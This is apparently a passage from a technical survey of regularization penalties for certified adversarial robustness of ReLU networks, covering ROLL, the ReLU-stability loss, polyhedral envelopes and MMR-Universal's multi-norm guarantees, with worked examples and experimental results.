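MMR needs the input gradient of every hidden neuron at every training step. It also measures distances with the affine functions at the training image, which may no longer hold once a neuron has switched. Other penalties avoid one or both of these problems, though some lack its link to a robustness guarantee.

In the table, $z$ is the input to a ReLU, $\nabla z$ is its gradient with respect to the image, and $l$ and $u$ are lower and upper bounds on $z$ over the perturbation ball. The last column gives the number of extra passes through a network with $d$ input values and $K$ classes.

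| Penalty | What training lowers | Extra passes per step |
|---|---|---|
| MMR | hinges on $\lvert z\rvert/\lVert\nabla z\rVert_q$ and on the decision margin | $d+1$ |
| ROLL | $\lVert\nabla z\rVert_2^2 + C\max(0, 1-\lvert z\rvert)$ | $d+1$, or a few with sampling |
| ReLU-stability loss | $-\tanh(1+u\,l)$ | 2 to 4 |
| Polyhedral envelope | hinge on the distance to a linear lower bound on each lead | those of a relaxation |
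| Local decision margin alone | hinge on the decision margin | $K-1$ |
| Region seeding | $\lvert z\rvert$, which pulls boundaries towards the data | none |

### ROLL: a support vector machine at every neuron

The direct way to enlarge the regions is to reward the $l_2$ region margin, the smallest ratio $|z_j|/\|\nabla z_j\|_2$ over all hidden neurons. Lee and colleagues argue that this objective is hard to optimize, because the minimum depends on a single neuron and the ratio can grow without limit as the gradient shrinks. They replace it in three steps:

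1. Dividing a neuron's incoming weights and constant by a positive number, and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number, changes neither the network's output nor its region boundaries. If the divisor is the smallest $|z_j|$ over the training set, then $|z_j| \ge 1$ at every training image afterwards. One can therefore require $|z_j| \ge 1$ without losing anything, as long as no ReLU input is exactly zero at a training image.
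2. Under this requirement, the distance to the neuron's boundary is at least $1/\|\nabla z_j\|_2$, so a smaller gradient guarantees a larger distance.
3. Instead of maximizing this reciprocal, training minimizes the squared gradient norm. A hinge with price $C$ replaces the strict requirement.

The penalty at an image $x$ is then

$$\max_j \Big[\|\nabla z_j(x)\|_2^2 + C\max\big(0,\; 1-|z_j(x)|\big)\Big].$$

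The maximum still acts on one neuron at a time, so the final version, called ROLL (for "robust local linearity"), averages over the neurons with the largest terms. The best models in the MNIST experiments averaged over all the neurons.

A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained to have the largest margin, by minimizing $\|w\|_2^2 + C\sum\max(0, 1-y(\langle w,x\rangle+b))$ over labelled points. ROLL has the same form at every neuron, but with the absolute value $|z|$ in place of $y(\langle w,x\rangle+b)$, because no label determines which side of the neuron's boundary an image belongs on. ROLL most closely resembles transductive support vector machines, which also learn from unlabelled points.

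Unlike the distance it replaces, the relaxed penalty depends on the scale of a neuron. In the example network at $(0,0)$, the first ReLU has $|z| = 5$ and a squared gradient norm of 25. Dividing its weights and constant by 5 lowers its term from 25 to 1 without moving its boundary. For one image at distance $d_j$ from a neuron's boundary, the smallest term that rescaling the neuron can give is $1/d_j^2$ if $Cd_j^2 \ge 2$, and $C - C^2d_j^2/4$ otherwise. With a small $C$, moving a nearby boundary away hardly lowers the penalty, which may be why larger values of $C$ gave larger margins in the experiments.

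The squared norm also makes the penalty much faster to compute. It is a sum over input coordinates, so summing over a few randomly chosen coordinates and multiplying by $d$ over the number chosen gives an unbiased estimate. This works only if the penalty averages over all neurons, because selecting the neurons with the largest estimated terms would favour those whose terms the sample happened to overestimate.

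Lee and colleagues tested ROLL on the MNIST network with four hidden layers whose margins were described earlier. They picked the models with the largest median margin on validation data, at the same accuracy as the network trained without ROLL and at one percentage point less. The margins in the table are $l_2$ distances for the 10,000 test images.

| Training | Accuracy | 25th percentile of $d_B$ | Median | 75th percentile | Distinct regions among the images |
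|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 | 10,000 |
| ROLL, $C = 0.25$ | 98% | 0.0037 | 0.0092 | 0.0182 | 9,986 |
| ROLL, $C = 1$ | 97% | 0.0125 | 0.0297 | 0.0604 | 8,523 |

The median margin grew about 15-fold at equal accuracy and about 50-fold at one point lower accuracy. Sampling three of the 784 pixels made a training step about nine times faster than with the full penalty, though it still took a little more than twice as long as plain training. Accuracy and margins were comparable to those with the full penalty. The margins are still small. Since the $l_\infty$ margin is never larger than the $l_2$ margin, a single region cannot certify an $l_\infty$ radius above 0.03 for half of the images, even in the network with lower accuracy. The single-region bound averaged 0.22 to 0.31 in $l_2$ for the MNIST networks trained with MMR, but those networks had different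 shapes, and their training used a target distance, which ROLL lacks.

On a recurrent network for identifying speakers, ROLL raised the median $l_2$ margin from 0.00006 to 0.0002 at equal accuracy, and to 0.0012 with accuracy one percentage point lower. Lee and colleagues tuned these models on the test set, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

### Stable gradients are not robustness

ROLL is designed to make gradients stable, which doesn't imply robustness. It contains no labels or class scores, so it doesn't push the decision boundary away from an image. In the more accurate of the two ROLL networks for MNIST, all images that share a region have the same label. In the less accurate one, similar-looking digits such as 1 and 7 sometimes share a region, so any decision boundary between them must cross that region.

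The largest experiment also measured gradients. Lee and colleagues took an 18-layer residual network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on Caltech-256, a dataset of photographs in 256 categories, at 299 by 299 pixels. The penalty used 120 random pixels per colour channel, out of 89,401. Region margins are infeasible to compute at this size, so they instead searched for the $l_\infty$ perturbation of size 8/256 that changes the gradient of the true class's score the most. They used a genetic algorithm because the gradient of a piecewise linear function is locally constant almost everywhere, so its derivative is zero and can't guide a gradient-based search.

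Over 1,024 test images, the median change in the gradient fell from 1,118 to 1,047 in the $l_1$ norm, and the largest fell from 5,474 to 3,883. Accuracy was almost the same, at 80.8% compared with 80.7%. These gains are modest compared with the MNIST results. The perturbations changed the prediction for 40 images with ROLL and 42 without it, but these counts don't measure robustness, because the perturbations were chosen to change the gradient, not to cause misclassifications.

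ROLL is the natural choice for reliable gradient-based explanations. To certify robustness, it would need an additional term for the decision margin.

### The ReLU-stability loss

A verifier doesn't need a neuron's boundary to be as far away as possible. It needs the neuron to keep its state throughout the ball of the radius to be certified. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, penalize the neurons that fail this condition. If $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper limits on a neuron's input over the ball, the neuron is stable when they have the same sign. The product of their signs would indicate this exactly, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so they use a smooth substitute and sum it over all neurons:

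$$-\tanh(1 + u\,l).$$

The value is close to $-1$ for a clearly stable neuron and close to 1 for one whose lower limit is far below zero and whose upper limit is far above it.

In the first layer, this is closely related to the distance in MMR. Over an $l_\infty$ ball of size $\varepsilon$, the limits are $z \pm \varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so

$$u\,l = z^2 - \varepsilon^2\|w\|_1^2,$$

which is positive exactly when the switching distance $|z|/\|w\|_1$ exceeds $\varepsilon$.

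In later layers, a penalty on a neuron's bounds over a ball can disagree with a penalty on its distance to the boundary at the data point. For example, the earlier second-layer ReLU receives $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - 2$, and its boundary appears to lie at distance 2 from $(0,0)$. Over an $l_\infty$ ball of size 1 around $(0,0)$, $z_1 = 3x_1+4x_2-5$ ranges from $-12$ to 2 and $z_2 = 4-x_1$ ranges from 3 to 5. These ranges give a lower bound of $3-2-2=-1$ and an upper bound of $5-0-2=3$ for $g$. The product of the bounds is $-3$, and the penalty is 0.96. The neuron does switch inside the ball, since $g = -1$ at $(1,1)$, but a penalty on the distance at the data point with a target of 1.5 would be zero.

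Xiao and colleagues compute the limits by interval arithmetic, which takes only matrix products and works with ordinary backpropagation. It needs no gradients of individual neurons, so the computation doesn't grow with the number of pixels as it does for the exact distances. The ranges it gives are loose, so the loss also penalizes some stable neurons. In the third layer of the MNIST networks, interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable neurons by 128.5%.

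A tighter version keeps track of neurons that are on throughout the ball, so that their contributions can cancel. Suppose two such neurons output $2+x$ and $2-x$, where $x$ is between 0 and 1. Plain interval arithmetic puts their sum between 3 and 5, whereas the tighter version gives exactly 4. The tighter version overestimated the number of unstable neurons in the third layer by less than 36.8%. But it needs more memory, and Xiao and colleagues went back to the plain version for their larger networks.

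The formula has two weaknesses. First, $\tanh$ is almost flat far from zero, so the loss gives training almost no signal to stabilize the first ReLU in the example, whose product is $-24$. Second, the loss depends on the neuron's scale. Dividing the neuron's weights and constant by 10 changes its limits to $-1.2$ and 0.2 and its penalty from 1 to $-0.64$, although its boundary hasn't moved. The training also penalizes absolute weights, which limits this effect by discouraging the larger outgoing weights that the next layer would need to compensate.

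### What stability gains in exact verification

Xiao and colleagues made a series of changes to a small convolutional network for MNIST, adding the loss last. They then verified each resulting network exactly with a mixed-integer solver at an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.1.

| Training, with each row adding to the one above | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Average solver time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
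| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 |
| Setting weights below 0.001 to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 |
| Simplifying ReLUs that rarely change state | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 |
| ReLU-stability loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.49 |

The solver had 120 seconds per image, except in the first row, where it had an hour but covered only the first 100 images. Most of the increase in the share of proved images came from sparser weights, which reduce the number of variables in the solver's problem. The stability loss mainly sped up verification, by a factor of 13 here and by factors of 4 to 13 across the three radii tested on MNIST.

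The loss did not make this network noticeably more robust to attacks. Under projected gradient descent with 40 steps, the network correctly classified 95.12% of the images when trained without the loss and 95.13% when trained with it. But the gap between this accuracy and the share of images proved robust shrank from 3.5 percentage points to 0.8.

A larger penalty weight stabilizes more neurons but lowers accuracy. Compared with training without the loss, the largest weight that Xiao and colleagues discuss reduced the number of unstable neurons to 16%, made verification 65 times faster and lowered test accuracy by one percentage point.

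On CIFAR-10, the loss reduced accuracy much more:

| $l_\infty$ radius | Stability loss | Test accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | no | 64.64% | 51.58% | 45.53% |
| 2/255 | yes | 61.12% | 49.92% | 45.93% |
| 8/255 | no | 50.69% | 31.28% | 7.09% |
| 8/255 | yes | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% |

At the larger radius, the loss nearly tripled the share of inputs proved robust but made the network less accurate and less robust to attack. At the smaller radius, it reduced test accuracy by 3.5 points and raised the share proved robust by only 0.4 points. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons.

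The method also had trouble with larger networks. At a radius of 0.3 on MNIST, a network with four convolutional layers was 93.25% accurate under attack, but the solver proved only 59.6% of the first 1,000 images robust. It proved 80.68% of images robust for the smaller network.

The stability loss suits a network that an exact solver will check at one fixed radius. It gives no guarantee at larger radii, because a neuron that is barely stable at 0.1 can switch at 0.11. According to Plate and colleagues, Tsay (2026) proposed two related penalties for networks inside optimization problems. One penalizes the size of the limits $l$ and $u$, and the other how loose the solver's linear relaxation is.

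### Polyhedral envelopes

The single-region guarantee is the smaller of $d_B$ and $d_D$. Liu and colleagues keep this structure but drop the requirement that the network be linear anywhere. For a chosen radius $\varepsilon$, a relaxation gives a linear lower bound on the lead over each rival class $s$ throughout the ball:

$$f_c(x+\delta) - f_s(x+\delta) \ge m_s + \langle a_s, \delta\rangle \quad \text{for all } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

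The perturbations for which all these lower bounds are positive form a polyhedron, which Liu and colleagues call the polyhedral envelope. Any perturbation that is smaller than $\varepsilon$ and stays inside the envelope leaves the prediction unchanged, so

$$\min\Big(\varepsilon,\; \min_{s\ne c}\frac{m_s}{\|a_s\|_q}\Big)$$

is a certified radius when all the $m_s$ are positive. The chosen radius takes the place of $d_B$, and the slope of the bound takes the place of the local gradient. The argument works for any activation function that has linear bounds, including smooth ones such as the sigmoid.

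In the example at $(0,0)$, the $l_2$ bounds from the triangle relaxation are:

| Radius $\varepsilon$ of the bound | $m$ | $\lVert a\rVert_2$ | $m/\lVert a\rVert_2$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.19 | 1.525 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 1.3 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.64 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

An ordinary test at $\varepsilon = 1.3$ would only show that the relaxation failed to prove robustness, but the envelope still certifies a radius of 0.88. The relaxation also gets looser as $\varepsilon$ grows. The certified radius therefore rises to a peak and then falls, so one has to search for the best $\varepsilon$ for each image.

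The training penalty is a hinge on the distances $m_s/\|a_s\|_q$, computed with the true class instead of the predicted one. As with MMR, a negative distance still provides a gradient for training. Nearly all of the computation goes into the linear bounds, after which the penalty takes only one division per rival. The penalty suits networks that will be certified with the same relaxation. It needs no separate term to push region boundaries away, because the bound already includes the effect of unstable neurons.

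### Centring the input in its region

MMR pushes a boundary away until it reaches a target distance. Geometric regularization instead moves the region so that the input lies closer to the region's analytic centre, the point in the region that maximizes $\sum_j \log|z_j(x)|$. The logarithm falls steeply near a boundary, so the nearest boundaries have the most influence. In the one-input network from the first section, an input of 0.2 lies between boundaries at 0 and 1. The derivative of the logarithm is $1/0.2 = 5$ for the nearer boundary and $1/0.8 = 1.25$ for the farther one, so a logarithmic penalty pushes the nearer boundary four times as hard.

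The analytic centre exists only if the region is bounded, which the limits on pixel values can ensure. It also depends on neurons that don't affect the region's shape. For example, a second ReLU that switches at 1 leaves the region between 0 and 1 unchanged but moves its centre from 0.5 to 1/3. An input can be exactly at the centre of a tiny region, so a penalty on the distance to the centre doesn't by itself enlarge the region. Summing $-\log d_j$ over the switching distances does reward larger regions, but it keeps pushing on boundaries that are already far away, which the hinge avoids.

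### Penalties on the decision margin alone

The large-margin training of Elsayed and colleagues (2018) uses a penalty similar to the decision term of MMR, so it estimates the distance to the decision boundary from the gradient at the data point. This estimate can be far from the true distance. In the example at $(0,0)$, raising the lead by 0.1 everywhere increases the estimate from 2 to 2.1, but the robust radius rises only from 1.237 to 1.255.

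A more accurate approach is to find the nearest point $x + \delta^*$ on the decision boundary and improve the network there. The rate at which the robust radius $r$ changes with a weight $\theta$ is

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{\|\nabla g(x+\delta^*)\|_q}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}(x+\delta^*),$$

where $g$ is the lead over the rival class at that point. In the example, the gradient norm there is 5.66, which gives an increase of $0.1/5.66 = 0.018$, as computed above. This is the idea behind max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which uses attacks to approximate the nearest boundary point. The amount of extra computation depends on the number of attack steps and not on the number of hidden neurons, and the activation function doesn't matter.

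Neither approach deliberately moves region boundaries away from the data, so the resulting networks can be robust but hard to verify. The smaller certified radii obtained without MMR's region term suggest this. Penalizing only the decision margin makes sense if testing with attacks is enough, but not if the aim is to prove robustness.

### Region seeding

Some recent work deliberately moves region boundaries towards the data. Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, argue that ordinary training creates far fewer regions near the data than the architecture allows, which limits how finely the network can fit them. They add a penalty on the inputs of the ReLUs in each layer,

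$$\frac{\|z^{(l)}(x)\|_2}{n_l},$$

where $n_l$ is the number of neurons in layer $l$. They average it over the batch, weight it by layer and reduce its strength over the course of training. ROLL's hinge pushes the same values $|z|$ in the opposite direction.

They prove that a neuron's boundary crosses a small neighbourhood of the image if $|z|$ is small enough relative to the gradient norm. They also prove that, under certain regularity conditions, each additional boundary that crosses the neighbourhood adds at least one region. The penalty does not include the gradient norm, so a network can lower the penalty by shrinking its weights without moving any boundary. On a two-dimensional toy problem, however, exact counts confirmed that the penalty increased the number of regions, with and without batch normalization.

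Wei and colleagues trained three convolutional networks and a vision transformer on ImageNet. The penalty raised accuracy early in training, and final accuracy was similar or slightly higher. In the main experiments, they report accuracy, training loss and region counts, but not robustness. When the penalty is strong, it works directly against a single-region certificate. Its effect on the finished network is less clear, because in the networks Humayun and colleagues studied, boundaries gathered around the data and then moved away late in training.

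### Removing regions after training

Plate and colleagues do the opposite, reducing the number of regions in a network that is already trained. Their aim is to speed up mixed-integer optimization problems that contain the network, for example in the design of chemical plants. The method starts by running the network on a large sample of inputs:

1. Find neurons that are off for at least 90% of the sample. If a small enough change to a neuron's constant would turn it off for the whole sample, make that change and remove the neuron. The limit on the change is 30% of the range of the neuron's input.
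2. Adjust the constants of the next layer to compensate for the average error.
3. Merge pairs of neurons in the same layer whose outputs are nearly proportional, apart from an offset, and which are both on for at least 95% of the sample.
4. Shift the constants of neurons that are almost always on, so that the solver can treat them as linear.

On a small network with random weights, this cut the number of regions from 107 to 44, and the outputs still closely matched the original ($R^2 = 0.998$). On the largest problem, which combines three networks with a model of aviation fuel production, computing time fell by 40% to 50%, and the solutions were within 1% of the reference. None of the test problems involves adversarial perturbations.

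The nearest evidence on robustness comes from the MNIST experiments of Xiao and colleagues, who use the same 90% threshold to simplify ReLUs. They replace a ReLU with zero if it is off for more than 90% of the training images, and with the identity function if it is on for more than 90%. This raised the proved share from 89.13% to 91.58% and nearly halved the solver's time, while test accuracy fell by only 0.05 points.

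A certificate for a simplified network doesn't automatically apply to the original. If the two networks' scores differ by at most $\eta$ anywhere in the ball, the simplified network must keep a lead of more than $2\eta$ throughout the ball to certify the original. Agreement on a sample of inputs doesn't establish this bound, since an attacker may choose an input where the networks differ much more. Deploying the simplified network is simpler, because the certificate then applies directly.

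## Getting guarantees for several norms at once

An attacker can make a slight change to every pixel or a large change to a few, and a guarantee against one kind of change may not cover the other. The penalties described so far each work with a single norm. Croce and Hein found that training that controls only the $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ norms can give a network guarantees for every $l_p$ norm with $p \ge 1$.

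### Why a guarantee in one norm does not carry over

The $l_\infty$ norm of a perturbation is never larger than its $l_2$ norm, which is never larger than its $l_1$ norm. A certified $l_\infty$ radius of 0.1 therefore also certifies a radius of 0.1 in $l_2$ and $l_1$, but no larger radius in either. For an MNIST image, the corners of this $l_\infty$ ball lie at an $l_2$ distance of $0.1\sqrt{784} = 2.8$, so the largest $l_2$ ball inside it reaches only 1/28 of the way to a corner. In the other direction, an $l_1$ radius of 1 certifies only $1/28 \approx 0.036$ in $l_2$ and $1/784 \approx 0.0013$ in $l_\infty$. These factors shrink as the number of pixels grows.

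If one ball contained the others, a guarantee for that ball would be enough. Croce and Hein chose radii for which this never happens. For $p < q$, this means that

$$\varepsilon_q < \varepsilon_p < d^{\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{q}}\,\varepsilon_q.$$

| Dataset | $l_1$ radius | $l_2$ radius | $l_\infty$ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 0.2 | 4/255 |
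| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.1 | 2/255 |

With the MNIST radii, an $l_\infty$ attacker can make changes that add up to 78.4 over the whole image, while an $l_1$ attacker's changes can add up to only 1 but can all be made to a single pixel.

On all four datasets, when ordinarily trained networks were attacked, none of the adversarial examples from an $l_1$ attack lay inside the $l_\infty$ ball, and none from an $l_\infty$ attack lay inside the $l_1$ ball. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, every adversarial example from an $l_2$ attack lay inside the $l_\infty$ ball, but training for provable $l_\infty$ robustness still gave almost no $l_2$ guarantee. The upper bounds on $l_2$ robust error were above 99%, even though $l_2$ attacks on the MNIST networks found errors of only 2.4% to 5.2%.

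On traffic signs, the missing guarantees reflected actual vulnerability. A network trained with Wong and Kolter's convex relaxation in $l_\infty$ had a proven $l_\infty$ robust error of at most 36.6%, but attacks of $l_1$ size 3 raised its error to 87.8%, compared with 60.5% for an ordinarily trained network.

Part of this conflict can come from the data. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, study a task with labels $\pm 1$ in which one coordinate usually equals the label. Each of the other $d$ coordinates is mostly noise, with a mean that has the label's sign and is of order $1/\sqrt d$. A classifier that uses the strong coordinate withstands $l_\infty$ perturbations below 1, but an $l_1$ attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on that coordinate. A classifier that adds up the weak coordinates withstands much larger $l_1$ perturbations,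 but an $l_\infty$ attacker can reverse all of them with tiny changes. They prove that, at suitable radii, every classifier's error averaged over the two attacks is at least one half, which a constant prediction achieves. They note that such distributions are much simpler than real data.

### The convex hull of two balls

Suppose that a classifier's prediction is constant on an $l_1$ ball of radius $\varepsilon_1$ and on an $l_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon_\infty$, with $\varepsilon_\infty < \varepsilon_1 < d\,\varepsilon_\infty$. A perturbation outside both balls must change some coordinate by more than $\varepsilon_\infty$, and its absolute changes must add up to more than $\varepsilon_1$. The smallest way to do this is to put $\varepsilon_\infty$ on one coordinate and spread the rest evenly over the others. The prediction is therefore constant up to an $l_p$ radius of

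$$\Big(\varepsilon_\infty^p + \frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^p}{(d-1)^{p-1}}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

This union bound holds for any classifier, but it is weak in high dimension. With the MNIST radii, it gives 0.105 in $l_2$, barely more than the 0.1 that follows from the $l_\infty$ ball alone.

An affine function allows a much stronger conclusion. If the lead of the predicted class is affine and positive on both balls, it is also positive on every straight line between a point of one ball and a point of the other. These lines fill the convex hull of the two balls, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. The same argument applies to the inputs of the ReLUs, because a linear region is an intersection of half-spaces. If a region contains both balls, it contains their hull. Croce and Hein prove that the smallest $l_p$ norm outside the hull is exactly

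$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\big(\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^q\big)^{1/q}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_\infty} - \Big\lfloor \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_\infty} \Big\rfloor, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q = 1.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fractional part of $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty$, and the formula does not depend on the dimension $d$. If the ratio is a whole number, the $l_2$ radius is $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}$.

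The formula can be derived from the dual norms used for linear classifiers:

1. Write a hyperplane that doesn't pass through the centre of the balls as $\langle v, \delta\rangle = 1$. Its $l_p$ distance from the centre is $1/\|v\|_q$.
2. The hyperplane stays out of the interior of the $l_1$ ball if $\|v\|_\infty \le 1/\varepsilon_1$, and out of the interior of the $l_\infty$ ball if $\|v\|_1 \le 1/\varepsilon_\infty$.
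3. The nearest such hyperplane in $l_p$ is the one with the largest $\|v\|_q$ under these two limits. If two entries of $v$ lie strictly between 0 and $1/\varepsilon_1$ in absolute value, moving weight from the smaller to the larger increases $\|v\|_q$ and leaves $\|v\|_1$ unchanged. The best $v$ therefore has $\lfloor\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty\rfloor$ entries equal to $1/\varepsilon_1$, one equal to $\alpha/\varepsilon_1$, and zeros elsewhere.
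4. Substituting this $v$ into $1/\|v\|_q$ gives the formula.

Croce and Hein arrive at the same $v$ by working out which corners of the two balls can span a face of the hull.

In $l_2$, the hull improves most on the union when $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty = \sqrt d$. The hull's radius is then about 3.8 times the union's in 784 dimensions and 5.3 times in 3,072. At the MNIST radii, the hull's radius is 0.316, three times the union's. At the CIFAR-10 radii, it is 0.125, compared with 0.037 for the union.

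The convex hull also covers attackers who mix the two kinds of perturbation, because its points are the possible mixtures. Tramèr and Boneh consider an attacker who adds a fraction $\beta$ of a perturbation from one ball to a fraction $1-\beta$ of one from the other. They prove that, against a linear classifier, this attacker succeeds on exactly the same inputs as one who must choose a single ball, and they extend the result to models that are linear within both balls.

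In the example network at $(0,0)$, the first ReLU's boundary $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 5$ sets the certified radii of 1.25 in $l_1$ and $5/7 \approx 0.714$ in $l_\infty$. Their ratio is 1.75, so $\alpha = 0.75$ and the hull's $l_2$ radius is

$$\frac{1.25}{\sqrt{1.75 - 0.75 + 0.5625}} = \frac{1.25}{1.25} = 1.$$

The region margin computed directly in $l_2$ is also 1, while the union bound gives only 0.89. The hull gives the exact margin here because the ReLU's boundary passes through the corner $(0, 1.25)$ of the $l_1$ ball and the corner $(0.714, 0.714)$ of the $l_\infty$ ball, so it contains an edge of the hull.

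With hundreds of inputs, the hull usually gives a smaller radius than computing the distance directly, because the formula must allow for the worst hyperplane compatible with the two radii. For a neuron whose gradient consists of 784 independent Gaussian numbers, the hull gives about 60% of the true $l_2$ distance. Once the gradients are available, computing $d_B$ and $d_D$ directly in any norm takes little extra work and gives a better certificate. The theorem is more useful in training, because controlling two distances is enough to control all the others.

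For a whole network, Croce and Hein set $\varepsilon_1$ to the smaller of $d_B$ and $d_D$ in $l_1$, and $\varepsilon_\infty$ to the smaller of the two in $l_\infty$. At every correctly classified input, inserting these values gives a lower bound on the robust radius in each $l_p$ norm between $l_1$ and $l_\infty$.

### MMR-Universal

MMR-Universal is a training penalty that applies the maximum margin regularizer in $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ at the same time. With the same sorted distances as in the single-norm penalty, now marked with their norm $p$, the penalty for $K$ classes is

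$$\sum_{p \in \{1,\infty\}} \lambda_p \left[ \frac{1}{k_B}\sum_{i=1}^{k_B} \max\Big(0, 1-\frac{d_{B,p}^i}{\gamma_p}\Big) + \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\max\Big(0, 1-\frac{\bar d_{D,p}^i}{\gamma_p}\Big)\right].$$

Each norm has its own target $\gamma_p$ and weight $\lambda_p$.

The $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ terms of the penalty act on different weights. In the example at $(0,0)$, the $l_1$ distance $5/4$ depends only on the larger weight, while the $l_\infty$ distance $5/7$ depends on the sum of both. Shrinking the weight 3 therefore increases the $l_\infty$ distance but not the $l_1$ distance. Changing the constant from $-5$ to $-7$ increases the $l_1$ distance to 1.75 and the $l_\infty$ distance to 1. It also increases the $l_2$ distance from 1 to 1.4, although the penalty has no $l_2$ term.

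The training procedure resembles the one for a single norm. Croce and Hein found that the best targets were usually one to two times the radius to certify. They lowered $k_B$ from 20% to 5% of the hidden units, a larger share than they used for a single norm. The $l_\infty$ part needed 4 times as much weight as the $l_1$ part on MNIST and traffic signs, 6 times as much on CIFAR-10 and about 13 times as much on Fashion-MNIST.

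### Results on the union of three balls

Croce and Hein tested small convolutional networks on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. The attacker could use any perturbation from the $l_1$, $l_2$ or $l_\infty$ ball at the radii in the earlier table. For the upper bound on the robust error, an image counts as an error unless it is certified for all three balls. They certified images with Wong and Kolter's convex relaxation for every norm and a mixed-integer solver for $l_\infty$ only, so the hull theorem contributed to these guarantees only through training.

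| Dataset | Test error, ordinary training | Test error, MMR-Universal | Robust error found by attacks | Proven upper bound | Lowest upper bound among ten other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.85% | 3.04% | 12.4% | 20.8% | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.32% | 18.57% | 43.5% | 52.9% | 86.8% |
| Traffic signs | 6.77% | 15.98% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.29% | 46.96% | 63.8% | 64.6% | 98.0% |

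The ten other networks include one with ordinary training and others that use adversarial training, Wong and Kolter's method, or MMR in a single norm. Most of their upper bounds are at or close to 100%.

These guarantees reduce accuracy, doubling the test error on CIFAR-10 and more than tripling it on MNIST. The certified CIFAR-10 network misclassifies almost half of the images without any attack, and the verifiers prove only 35.4% of all images both correct and robust.

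On MNIST, the 20.8% bound comes from the $l_1$ ball, where attacks found an error of only 6.4%. For $l_\infty$, the exact solver closed the gap between the bound and the attack error, at 12.4%. Croce and Hein explain that the solver depends on preprocessing that is effective only for $l_\infty$, so the $l_1$ and $l_2$ bounds come from the looser relaxation. A better $l_1$ verifier might lower the 20.8% bound without any change to the network.

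Adversarial training on all three norms gave lower attack-based errors than MMR-Universal on every dataset (4.9%, 29.6%, 45.2% and 57.1%, in the order of the table). The verifiers could not certify any image for these networks, so their true robustness is unknown. Attack results for several norms can be particularly misleading. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on gradient-based attacks in all three norms. It appeared robust to $l_1$ and $l_2$ until gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to 52%.

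For traffic signs, MMR-Universal provably has a lower robust error than the other nine networks. Its robust error is at most 52.4%, while attacks found robust errors of at least 57.6% for each of the others.

Penalizing one norm and using adversarial training in the other didn't give guarantees in both. On MNIST, a network trained with an $l_1$ penalty and $l_\infty$ attacks had a test error of 0.99% and proven upper bounds on robust test error of 15.7% in $l_1$, 25.4% in $l_2$ and 100% in $l_\infty$. A network trained with an $l_\infty$ penalty and $l_1$ attacks had an $l_\infty$ bound of 30.2% but no certified images in $l_1$ or $l_2$.

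Croce and Hein also trained a larger architecture and saw no significant improvement. They used only the relaxation on these networks because exact verification takes more computation as networks grow. On MNIST, the $l_1$ bound fell to 11.2%, but the union bound on the error was 48.8%. The CIFAR-10 network had a test error of 45.09% and an upper bound of 69.9%.

### Later training for several norms

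The hull theorem has also influenced training for robustness to attacks rather than for provable guarantees. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, use the common CIFAR-10 radii of 12 in $l_1$, 0.5 in $l_2$ and 8/255 in $l_\infty$. At these radii, the union of the $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ balls gives an $l_2$ radius below 0.22, while their convex hull gives about 0.61. Croce and Hein conjecture that neural networks behave at least approximately like affine classifiers in this respect, so training on $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ attacks alone should be enough for robustness in all three norms.

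They tested this on an 18-layer residual network that already had $l_\infty$ adversarial training. After three more epochs that alternated between $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ attacks, its accuracy under the union of $l_1$, $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ attacks rose from 7.7% to 42.2%. Methods that also train on $l_2$ attacks reached 40.6% to 42.6%. Its accuracy under $l_2$ attacks alone was 68.1%, as good as with those methods, even though the new training included no $l_2$ attacks. This supports the conjecture, though attacks cannot prove robustness. According to the same paper, the provable method works only for small networks and relatively small radii.

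Most certified training still covers only $l_\infty$. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for such methods, attributes this to the difficulty of passing other balls through a network, since the exact shape of an $l_2$ ball is hard to track after a linear layer and a ReLU. It also notes that one $l_2$ certification method was tested only on networks with 192 hidden units, while the network in *CTBENCH* has more than 10 million parameters. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes the restriction to $l_\infty$ as standard.

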